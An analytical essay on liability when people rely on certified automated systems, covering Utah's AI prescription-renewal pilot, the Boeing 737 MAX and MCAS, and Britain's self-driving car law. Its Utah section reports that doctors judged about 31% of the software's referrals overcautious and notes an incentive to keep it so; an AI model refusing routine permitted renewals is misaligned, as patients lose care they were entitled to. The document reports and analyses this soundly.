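TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information before approving the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious, or about nine of every 100 requests.

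A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor thought the renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That figure overstates the software's performance because only disagreements got a second review, which could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors and presumably knew what the software had recommended, and knowing a recommendation tends to make people agree with it.

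About three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is reassuring, but rare errors are hard to find in a small pilot. Software that made a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of 100 would have about an 8% chance of completing 250 renewals without one.

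About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. A doctor had approved every renewal until then, so the results showed how the software performs with a doctor checking it.

### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board, which had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and drug interactions. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't address the later phases, which are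 the reason for having a pilot.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published in May, gives a better reply by comparing the software with what already happens. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission, and doctors covering for colleagues often approve queues of refill requests after little individual review. Some patients also stop taking their medicine because renewing it is difficult.

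The office conceded that the comparison has limits. The pilot treats chronic illness, where a patient's past test results matter most, and pharmacy records don't reliably contain them. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or have a free video visit, but not refuse those who decline. It also asked that flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, be removed from the list, and that the software renew certain blood thinners only with current laboratory results on file. Those requests suggest that the doctors' objections had some merit, since the original list was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

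In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, objected that agreement between the software and its reviewers does not by itself show that the software is safe. It opposed moving to autonomous renewals without independent evidence, and wanted the state to make clear who is responsible before reducing physician review. The State of Utah has since told the licensing board, in its *Healthcare AI* slides, that an independent evaluation has begun.

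### Who answers for a bad renewal

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said of liability that "we will take the risk", according to IT Brief UK. The company also chose to buy a malpractice policy that explicitly covers the AI, although the agreement required only adequate financial resources, not insurance.

Doctronic's contract with patients was much less generous. When the Utah office reviewed the terms of service in May, they still included a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and not apply the cap to the pilot.

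Doctronic's *Terms of Service* now exempt Utah renewals from the $200 cap, but still limit the company's liability to its insurance limits, which they don't specify. If the policy paid up to $1 million, a patient's injuries cost $3 million, and a court enforced the limit, she could be $2 million short. Her claim would also go to private arbitration unless she had opted out within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms.

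Under the same terms, each renewal counts as the practice of medicine by a named Doctronic doctor, whether or not that doctor reviewed it. The state has agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, but a patient can still sue her. In the later phases she could therefore face a malpractice claim over a decision she never saw, much like the human operators in Elish's crumple zone. How badly a claim would hurt her depends on the insurance. It is also unclear whether the company would have the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have not worked this out, mostly because nobody has asked them to decide it.

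### Excluded patients and ignored referrals

A clinician can safely rely on an autonomous system if an identifiable, insured company takes over the risk of a wrong answer. The company can price that risk only for a defined use, so a clinician who uses the system for anything else bears the risk again.

Suppose a clinic uses the eye test on a pregnant woman with diabetes. The result is negative, the clinic tells her to return in 12 months, and her retinopathy gets much worse before then. Digital Diagnostics could say that its promise never covered her, and the clinic would struggle to explain why it ignored the warning about pregnancy. This seems fair, because a clinic can easily ask a patient whether she is pregnant but can't easily find retinopathy in a photograph.

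A correct result can also fail to help the patient. Wolf and colleagues tried the eye test in 2024 on people aged 8 to 21, who are younger than the authorised users. Of the 25 with abnormal results, 16 went on to see an eye specialist. Because the software had also flagged the other nine, the developer would bear little blame if one of them lost their sight. The clinic could be negligent if it never passed on the result, but if it explained the danger and offered an appointment, the patient would probably bear the loss.

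The problem is harder in Utah, where some referrals are unnecessary. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that patients can get a free video consultation when the software declines a renewal. Some won't use it, and one who runs out of her blood thinner might have a stroke, even though a doctor would have renewed the prescription. If Doctronic is liable for bad renewals but rarely for bad refusals, it has a reason to keep the software overcautious, although it also wants to attract patients by approving more requests.

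Patients can also lose protection through what they tell the software. Doctronic's terms generally don't make patients cover claims about Utah renewals, unless a patient knowingly gives false or materially incomplete information. For example, a woman on a blood thinner might take ibuprofen every day for back pain, which raises her risk of bleeding. When the software asks what other drugs she takes, she doesn't mention it because she bought it at a supermarket and doesn't think of it as a drug. If she then has a serious bleed, the company might argue that she knowingly left it out. She would answer that it was an honest mistake and that the software should have asked specifically about painkillers.

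## The Boeing 737 MAX and its type certificate

An airline that leases a jet, like a clinic that buys the autonomous eye test, can't examine the design itself, so it relies on a regulator's finding. This has worked well enough for decades that some people now want an "FAA for AI", modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case of this arrangement failing. Two of these aircraft crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, but the pilots of the first aircraft did not know it existed, and its certifier did not know how powerful it had become.

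### What the FAA certifies

The FAA issues three kinds of certificate before an airliner can carry passengers. A type certificate approves the design, after the FAA finds that it meets the agency's minimum safety standards. A production certificate lets a factory build copies. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

A manufacturer that modifies an existing aircraft design can apply for an amended type certificate, and the parts it doesn't change can often stay under older rules. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the MAX was the 12th model derived from the original 737, and on 8 March 2017 the FAA amended the 737's type certificate to cover it.

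Congress lets the FAA delegate some of its findings to private individuals and companies, and since 2009 a unit of Boeing employees has checked compliance on the FAA's behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general counted about 1,500 people in the unit and fewer than 50 FAA staff overseeing their work. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to the unit. These plans set out how Boeing would show that each part of the design met the rules.

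There is a decent argument for delegation. Boeing's engineers understand its aircraft better than anyone else, and the FAA could not hire enough people to repeat their work. A committee that the transportation secretary appointed after the crashes concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective, and that certifying the MAX as a new type would not have made it safer. But the Boeing employees who make the findings depend on the company for pay and promotion, and they can tell the FAA only what they know and are willing to report.

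The airline sees none of this, but it can assume that the design meets the standards and that the manuals contain what pilots need to know. The FAA also decides how much extra training pilots need when they move from an older model to a new one. The airline still has to maintain the aircraft, train its crews to at least that level and obey later safety orders. The captain has to decide whether the aircraft is fit to fly, but checking the maintenance log, the fuel and any visible damage doesn't show how the software will behave if a sensor fails.

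### How MCAS became dangerous

Boeing wanted a more fuel-efficient 737 to compete with the Airbus A320neo, so it fitted larger engines and mounted them higher and further forward. When the aircraft flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air, called a high angle of attack, the engine casings produced extra lift, which made the nose rise more easily than the FAA's handling rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

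Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never make. In 2016, flight tests showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover those conditions.

| | Original design | After the 2016 change |
|---|---|---|
| Where it could act | High-speed manoeuvres | Low speeds as well |
| What triggered it | High angle of attack together with high g-force | High angle of attack alone |
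| How far it could move the stabiliser each time | About 0.6 degrees | Up to 2.5 degrees |

The g-force condition had worked as a crude cross-check, because a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could not trigger the original version of MCAS during gentle flight. After Boeing removed the condition, one bad reading was enough to trigger MCAS. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Whenever a pilot corrected the movement with the trim switches on the control column, MCAS waited five seconds and, if the reading was still high, pushed the nose down again.

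MCAS's reliance on one sensor got through certification largely because of how Boeing rated the danger. FAA guidance allows a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. It allows a "catastrophic" one only about once in a billion, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, which investigated the first crash, noted in 2019 that this rating spared Boeing the more rigorous analysis that worse failures require. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

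The rating in turn depended on Boeing's assumption, which FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees by then. If a pilot took ten seconds, it would have moved the full 2.5 degrees.

Boeing had evidence that four seconds was optimistic. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority's staff, found that in 2012, before the system became more powerful, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency.

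The simulator tests were also too easy. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an MCAS activation without simulating the sensor failure that would cause it. A failed sensor also makes the captain's and first officer's speed and altitude readings disagree, and it sets off a stall warning that shakes the control column. Pilots have to work out which of these problems to deal with first.

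### Why the pilots had not heard of it

Airlines save money when pilots can move to a new model without simulator training, and Boeing had promised them that the MAX wouldn't require it. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA did require it. According to minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and more training.

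Boeing later asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials responsible for training did not know that MCAS could now act at low speeds, and they decided that experienced 737 pilots needed only a computer-based course.

Pilots at an airline that followed the certified training exactly would never have heard of MCAS. This problem differs from automation complacency, because pilots can't monitor a system that their manual doesn't mention.

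The House Transportation Committee found that Lion Air, an Indonesian carrier, asked about simulator training for its MAX pilots in 2017, and that Boeing employees talked it out of the idea. Simulators at the time didn't reproduce an MCAS failure, so the training might not have helped. But it is hard to blame a user for stopping at the certified minimum when the maker had argued against doing more.

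### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS kept pushing the nose down until a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, suggested turning off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. The crew did so and landed safely, but their written report left out the stall warning and how they had dealt with the problem. Lion Air's engineers did not find the faulty sensor.

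The next morning the same aircraft took off as Flight 610 with a different crew. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died.

Boeing and the FAA responded within days by reminding pilots of the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and Boeing told airlines that MCAS existed. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

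On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The pilots switched off the stabiliser motor, as the procedure required. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail stopped them from turning the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Aviation authorities around the world then grounded the MAX.

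### From pilot error to design error

After the first crash, Boeing stressed in a public statement that the crew on the plane's previous flight had handled the same problem, and questioned whether the Flight 610 crew had followed the checklist. In April 2019, its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that in some cases pilots had not completely followed the procedures. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House Transportation Committee, told a hearing that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

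This is close to the pattern Elish described in the Air France crash. The certificate supported it because Boeing and the FAA had both officially accepted that a competent crew would recover within seconds. When two crews failed to recover, people who trusted the certificate naturally asked what was wrong with the crews.

The investigators spread the blame more widely. Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors, including the assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor and the missing information in the manuals, as well as the miscalibrated sensor, Lion Air's poor records of earlier faults and the crew's coordination. The House Transportation Committee's press release *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quoted the committee's finding of faulty assumptions by engineers, a lack of openness by managers and "grossly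 insufficient oversight by the FAA".

The dispute about the Ethiopian pilots was never fully resolved. Ethiopia's final report in 2022 attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had started the emergency, but thought the report should also have said that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures, including controlling their speed. These views can both be right, because a design that needed near-perfect flying within seconds was unsafe even if better flying might have saved the aircraft.

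A trace of the earlier view remains in American case law. The federal appeals court decision *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (5th Cir. 2026) says that "pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes to MCAS caused the crashes. Someone who read only that statement could easily miss that the pilots were unfamiliar with the changes because Boeing had left the changes out of the manual.

### Who has paid the families

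Boeing has paid most of the compensation. It settled the vast majority of claims on confidential terms and accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, so the few juries that have heard those cases only had to decide how much to award the families.

In November 2025, a jury awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations environmental consultant. The next award, in May 2026, gave Samya Stumo's family $21 million for what she went through on the flight, $16.5 million for the loss of her companionship and $12 million for their grief, according to Yamat's *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old who died* (2026). In August, a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, an engineer with the World Food Programme, according to AFP's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). His widow had wanted a jury's verdict,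 not a settlement. She heard Boeing admit in open court that it was 100% responsible for the crash, according to Finn's *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

Because Boeing admitted 100% of the liability, no share was left for the pilots or the airline, and these juries never had to weigh the type certificate as evidence. Stumo's family also wanted punitive damages from Boeing executives and suppliers, but the court dismissed those claims. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million to family* (2026) reported that the family's lawyers planned to appeal.

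Ethiopian Airlines could not have avoided all liability by citing the certificate. The Montreal Convention, a treaty that covers most international flights, makes an airline pay proven damages up to a set amount for each passenger who dies, even if it did nothing wrong. In 2019 the amount was a little over $150,000. The airline is also liable for proven damages above that amount unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was entirely to blame.

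A certificate could help with that proof, but less so once the airline has learned of a danger. After November 2018, an airline that flew the MAX would have had to show that it passed on the new warning and made sure its pilots understood it. This division seems sensible because passengers get a basic sum without a dispute, and the airline still has a reason to act on dangers it learns of after certification.

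### The criminal case

Prosecutors treated the FAA, which had certified the plane, as the victim. In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility, and the department agreed to defer prosecution. The department charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

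The case against the company lasted almost five years. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the judge ruled in October 2022 that the conspiracy had directly harmed relatives of the people who died, which gave them rights as crime victims. In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run a proper fraud-prevention programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal in December 2024.

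The department and Boeing replaced it with an agreement not to prosecute, under which Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families and safety improvements. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. Paul Cassell, who represents some of the families, wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the judge had found the agreement contrary to the public interest but saw no legal basis for blocking it. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

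Boeing has admitted that its employees deceived the FAA, but no court has convicted anyone of it. Such fraud also weakens everyone else's grounds for relying on the certificate, because an airline that trusts the FAA is trusting what the manufacturer told the agency.

### LOT's fraud claim

LOT Polish Airlines came closest to testing that reliance in court. It had leased MAX aircraft from leasing companies, and regulators then grounded them for about 20 months. Maciej Wilk, a former LOT executive, testified that pilot training costs were central to the airline's choice of the MAX over the Airbus A320 family, according to ch-aviation's *Lawyers for LOT and Boeing fire first shots in MAX case*. LOT said that Boeing had described the MAX as safe and essentially the same as the previous 737, and that it would never have signed the leases if it had known about MCAS.

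Boeing answered that its contract terms limited customers to the repair or replacement of defective aircraft. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Keeps LOT's 737 MAX Fraud Claims Alive* reports that Judge Ricardo Martinez partly agreed and dismissed the claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of implied warranties. LOT could have won the first claim by showing that Boeing's assurances were careless, but after the ruling it had to prove fraud.

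Fraud is much harder to prove. In Washington State, where LOT sued, it has nine elements, which Smith (1996) listed for the state's highest court in *Stiley v. Block*. LOT had to show that Boeing stated an existing fact, that the fact was important and false, and that Boeing knew it was false and meant LOT to act on it. LOT also had to show that it did not know the truth, relied on the statement, had a right to rely on it and lost money as a result. A second claim, for concealment, was that Boeing had stayed silent about facts it had a duty to disclose.

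LOT had to prove every element with "clear, cogent and convincing" evidence. Washington courts take this to mean that each element must be highly probable, whereas in an ordinary negligence case it only has to be more likely than not. A juror who thought there was a 60% chance that Boeing had knowingly misled LOT should have found for Boeing.

On 22 May 2026, after a two-week trial and three hours of deliberation, the jury answered "no" on both claims. Chakraborty's *Boeing Beats LOT Polish Airlines in Historic 737 MAX Trial* reports that jurors had to state on the verdict form only whether LOT had proved every element of each claim, so the form doesn't show which element they found unproved.

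There are several possible reasons. Boeing admitted that its technical pilots had withheld information from the FAA, but denied defrauding LOT in its dealings with the airline. The lease dates could also have weakened LOT's case. LOT signed the first lease on 30 September 2016. According to the government, Boeing's chief technical pilot didn't discover until about six weeks later that MCAS could act at low speeds. LOT signed the last lease on 6 December 2018, after the Lion Air crash and after Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, so it would have struggled to show that it still didn't know about the system.

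The verdict therefore does not decide whether LOT was reasonable to trust a certified aircraft, given what it could have found out. Fraud depends mainly on what Boeing knew and intended, so the jurors could have thought that LOT did everything a sensible airline would do and still have doubted that Boeing set out to deceive it. LOT's right to rely was one of the nine elements, but the jury made no separate finding on it.

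Boeing's lawyer also asked the jury whether a fraud victim would go on flying the MAX every day. The question was probably effective, since LOT operated 24 of them by February 2026. It is weaker as an argument about reliance, because LOT now flies the MAX with corrected software and better-trained pilots, which is little evidence of whether it would have leased the original version with full information.

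Reports of the damages LOT sought differ because its figure changed. AFP's *Trial opens in airline's suit over Boeing 737 MAX grounding* (2026) took "no less than $250 million" from the original 2021 complaint, and ch-aviation still used $250 million after the verdict. ch-aviation's *Boeing seeks to block revised B737 MAX claim from LOT* (2026) reported that LOT's expert had put the losses at $195.2 million, then raised them to $203.6 million shortly before the trial was due to start. Catchpole's Reuters report on the verdict and Riley's *Jury Clears Boeing In LOT Polish Airlines' 737 Fraud Suit* (2026) both put the amount sought at $153 million. This is the best figure for what LOT wanted at trial, though the jury never considered it.

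### Why the FAA did not pay

Stumo's family also tried to hold the certifier responsible. The targets of the lawsuit they announced in April 2019 included the FAA, Boeing, Ethiopian Airlines and Rosemount Aerospace, which made the sensor. But American law makes it very hard to recover money from the FAA for a bad certificate.

People can sue the federal government for its employees' negligence only where Congress allows it. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many such suits but excludes those based on a "discretionary function", meaning a decision that involves judgement about policy. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this exception to aircraft certification. In 1973, a fire started in a lavatory waste bin on a Varig Boeing 707 approaching Paris, and smoke and toxic gases killed most of the people on board. The airline and the victims' families argued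 that the FAA's predecessor should not have certified the 707, because the bin did not meet the fire-safety rules.

The Court ruled unanimously for the government. The maker must ensure that an aircraft meets the rules, and the agency only spot-checks its work. Because its staff and money are limited, the agency chooses how much to check and where to risk missing something. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the FAA's duty was "to promote safety in air transportation, not to insure it".

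The reasoning applies even more easily to the MAX, since the decision to delegate is a choice about how to use limited staff. There is a good reason for the immunity, because if the FAA had to pay for every defect it missed, it might take years longer to certify each aircraft or refuse useful changes. But the immunity also leaves the FAA with no financial reason to be careful in making a finding that everyone else relies on. A private certifier would not have this protection, though it might have others.

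The immunity does not apply when officials skip a mandatory step. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a child who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that a federal agency had licensed it without first obtaining required test data. The Supreme Court let the case continue because officials have no discretion to ignore such a requirement. Families could in theory argue that the FAA skipped a mandatory step for the MAX. But the Tort Claims Act also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, and the Supreme Court held in 2004 that this covers any injury suffered abroad, even if the careless decision was made in the United States. The exclusion would probably bar a claim over a crash in Ethiopia.

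### Why the certificate does not protect the maker

*Varig* protects the FAA partly because the maker is responsible for the design. If the maker could also avoid liability by pointing to the FAA's certificate, the injured person might have nobody left to sue. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that defense.

David Sikkelee died in 2005 when the Cessna he was flying crashed after take-off in North Carolina. His widow, Jill, blamed the design of the engine's carburettor and sued several companies, including Lycoming, the engine's manufacturer. The trial judge ruled for Lycoming on the design claims because the engine's type certificate showed that it met the federal standard. The Third Circuit reversed. It held that a type certificate shows that a design meets the federal minimum, and that states may require more through product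 liability law.

Lycoming then argued that it couldn't obey both sets of rules, since it needed the FAA's permission to change the design. In 2018 the same court rejected this argument by two votes to one. Lycoming could have asked for permission, and nothing suggested that the FAA would have refused.

The FAA's review of a new airliner is far closer to the premarket approval in *Riegel* than to the quick 510(k) comparison, yet only premarket approval blocks design claims. This is because the medical device law expressly displaces state requirements, whereas the Federal Aviation Act preserves other legal remedies. In 1994, Congress also barred most suits over small aircraft and parts more than 18 years old, which would have been largely pointless if a type certificate already blocked such suits.

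The Third Circuit's decision binds only federal courts in its own region, and a jury can still hear about the certificate as evidence. But the MAX suggests that the rule is right. The FAA never decided that a powerful MCAS that relied on one sensor was acceptable, because the people deciding about training did not know that version existed. Under Geistfeld's principle that courts should defer to what a regulator actually decided, courts would have little to defer to in this case.

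### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. The act kept delegation but placed several restrictions on it.

Makers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and they face civil penalties for knowingly hiding such information. Before the FAA delegates a finding about a critical design feature, it must review the maker's assumptions about how pilots will behave. That rule is a response to the four-second assumption. The FAA must also approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and assign them advisers at the agency, and the Act penalises managers who interfere with those employees' work.

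Another provision required newly certified airliners to have modern crew-alerting systems from the end of 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by then, so Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. These included a way to check the two angle-of-attack sensors against a third source.

The Act also created an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegation unit so that managers had fewer opportunities to retaliate against the unit's members. Managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings.

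Congress did not change the liability rules. An airline still cannot inspect the software in the aircraft it flies, and the FAA can still rely on *Varig* as a defense if it approves another aircraft without learning what the software does.

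## Self-driving cars and the driver's immunity in British law

Britain has decided that a certificate for a self-driving car should protect the person behind the wheel, whereas FDA clearance does not protect a radiologist who misses a tumour and the FAA's certificate did not protect Boeing. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, once the government has authorised a car to drive itself and the driver has switched the feature on, prosecutors generally can't charge her over how the car drives. The company behind the car answers to a regulator instead. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* requires the car's insurer to compensate people the car injures.

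The 2024 Act grew out of a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two public bodies that recommend changes to the law.

### The self-driving test

The Secretary of State for Transport is the certifier and can authorise a car only if it passes the self-driving test. The test requires that the developer designed the car to travel autonomously and that the car can do so safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or the road with a view to stepping in immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.

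A car can pass the test for only some places and conditions, so an authorisation might cover motorways in dry weather but not city streets. It must also state how the user turns the feature on and off.

Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, which will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. This company has general responsibility for making sure the car continues to pass the test. It must be competent, of good repute and in good financial standing. A public register will record the company responsible for each car.

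Some features will need a person in the car who can take over. That person is the "user-in-charge" while the feature is on and they aren't controlling the car. Other features, such as those in a robotaxi, won't need one. A licensed company called a no-user-in-charge operator then has to detect and respond to problems during the journey, and the people inside are passengers.

### Which offences the immunity covers

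The user-in-charge is immune from any offence that arises from the way the car drives. The immunity covers dangerous driving, careless driving, speeding and minor infractions that lead only to a penalty charge. It starts when she has turned the self-driving feature on and stopped controlling the car. For everything else, the law still treats her as the driver. The Law Society of Scotland's *Rules of the driverless road* gives children's seatbelts and insecure loads as examples of what she still has to check.

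| What happens while the feature is on | Can prosecutors charge the user-in-charge? |
|---|---|
| The car speeds, runs a red light or changes lanes dangerously | No |
| The car fails to signal or to turn on its lights | No |
| The user is drunk or has no licence | Yes |
| A child in the car has no seatbelt on | Yes |
| The car enters a toll road and nobody pays | Yes |
| The car stops somewhere illegal and the user walks away from it | Yes |
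| The user has tampered with the car so that the feature works where it has no authorisation | Yes |

The exceptions are sensible because they all concern things a person can deal with without watching the road. A new offence in the Act is sensible for the same reason. It applies if the car's condition would make it dangerous to use and this would have been obvious to a competent and careful user when she turned the feature on, for example because a sensor was hanging off the bumper. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if someone dies.

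Two other clauses protect people who reasonably relied on the authorisation. A user keeps her immunity if the government suspends or withdraws the authorisation and she could not reasonably have known. She also keeps it if the car gets into trouble and she takes over too late to prevent an accident. For example, if the car enters a bend much too fast and she grabs the wheel a second before it leaves the road, she is immune unless her driving in that second fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. The second clause should protect her from the kind of blame that the Air France pilots received.

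In court, however, the user has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time, which will often depend on the car's own data. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission noted in their full report that international rules for automated lane-keeping systems required a car to record when the system turned on, turned off or asked the user to take over, but not where this happened. Early systems might also fail to register a collision with a pedestrian. The Commissions recommended recording the location too. Without good records, an innocent user could struggle to prove her immunity, and the company holding the data might prefer the court to think that she was driving.

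### Why the user does not have to watch the road

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission rejected a compromise in which the car drives but the person keeps an eye on it, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that usually works, as the experiments on complacency found. *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a summary of their joint report, concludes that the law should not hold people accountable for failing to notice problems once their eyes and minds have wandered from the road.

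The Commissions also rejected narrower duties. SAE International, an engineering standards body, suggested that users should respond to evident failures such as a burst tyre. German law expects them to respond to "obvious circumstances", and French law to emergency vehicles. The Commissions replied that even attentive drivers often can't control a car after a tyre bursts. A user might also miss a siren because she is deaf or playing loud music.

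They therefore recommended that a car should qualify as self-driving only if it is safe enough when the user responds only to a clear request to take over. It doesn't have to cope with a plane landing on the motorway. But floods and ambulances are common, so a car that can't handle them must recognise this and either hand over in good time or stop safely.

The British rule is almost the reverse of the FDA's exemption for decision-support software, which lets a product avoid review because a doctor is supposed to check its recommendations. A British self-driving car must be shown to be safe without relying on a human to watch it. This approach seems better because it makes the developer show that the car is safe with the inattentive user it will probably have.

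The Commissions recommended that the user be allowed to use a built-in screen if it switches off when the car signals her to take over, but not allowed to use a hand-held phone or sleep.

### When the car asks the person to take over

The Act calls this request a transition demand, and it gives the user a set period in which to take control. The government must impose requirements aimed at five things:

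1. Anyone who may legally be the user-in-charge, including a disabled person, can notice the request.
2. The period is long enough for her to prepare and take control.
3. The car keeps driving itself safely and legally until the period ends.
4. A second alert tells her when it has ended.
5. The car deals safely with the situation if she still hasn't taken over.

The Commissions wanted cars to alert the user with vibration as well as lights and sound. If the user did not respond, they expected the car to at least come to a controlled stop in its lane. They found no clear evidence on how long people need to respond. Reviews suggested that ten seconds might be enough. A car at 70 miles per hour travels about 310 metres in that time.

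The user keeps her immunity throughout this period. It ends when the period does, even if she hasn't touched the wheel.

### The insurer pays first

The immunity covers only criminal law. Compensation comes under the 2018 Act, which applies when a car causes an accident while driving itself. The car's insurer has to pay the injured person directly, so she doesn't have to prove that anybody was at fault. This applies even if she was the person in the driving seat.

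The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is legally responsible, such as the manufacturer or another driver. It could claim against the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, Britain's strict product liability law, though it is uncertain whether that law covers software supplied separately from the car.

Owners still have a reason to keep their cars' software up to date. Under the 2018 Act, a policy can exclude cover for the owner's own injuries if she failed to install an update that she knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

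### One crash, two results

Suppose Priya's car has a feature authorised for motorways, with a ten-second takeover period. She turns it on and starts reading a report on the built-in screen. The car moves into the next lane and hits a motorcyclist, whose injuries cost £400,000.

Priya has not committed careless driving, although she would have if she had been reading while driving an ordinary car. Her insurer pays the motorcyclist £400,000, or £300,000 if he was 25% to blame because he was speeding. The insurer can then sue the manufacturer, but it has to prove a defect or carelessness. If it can't, it bears the cost and will presumably pass it on to car owners in higher premiums.

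This arrangement is better for the injured person than the one for the autonomous eye test, where a patient may still have to prove a defect. The motorcyclist gets paid first, and two companies with lawyers and access to evidence argue about the defect afterwards.

The lane change counts as a "traffic infraction" if a human driver would have committed an offence by making it. A single infraction is enough for the Secretary of State to restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and the manufacturer may also be fined. The manufacturer can't be guilty of careless driving, because the Commissions wanted regulators to concentrate on finding out what went wrong and preventing it from happening again. But withholding safety information from the regulator, or giving it false information, is a crime, and a more serious one if somebody dies.

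Now suppose the car detects a flood ahead, which it is not authorised to drive through. The screen goes blank, an alarm sounds and Priya's seat vibrates, but she assumes the car will deal with it. Ten seconds later she gets the second alert. The car brakes to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights on, and the same motorcyclist runs into the back of it.

Priya's immunity ended when the ten seconds ran out, so prosecutors could charge her with careless driving for failing to take over. They would still have to prove the offence, because the Act does not treat everything the car does as if she had done it. But she would struggle to explain why a careful driver would have ignored the alarm.

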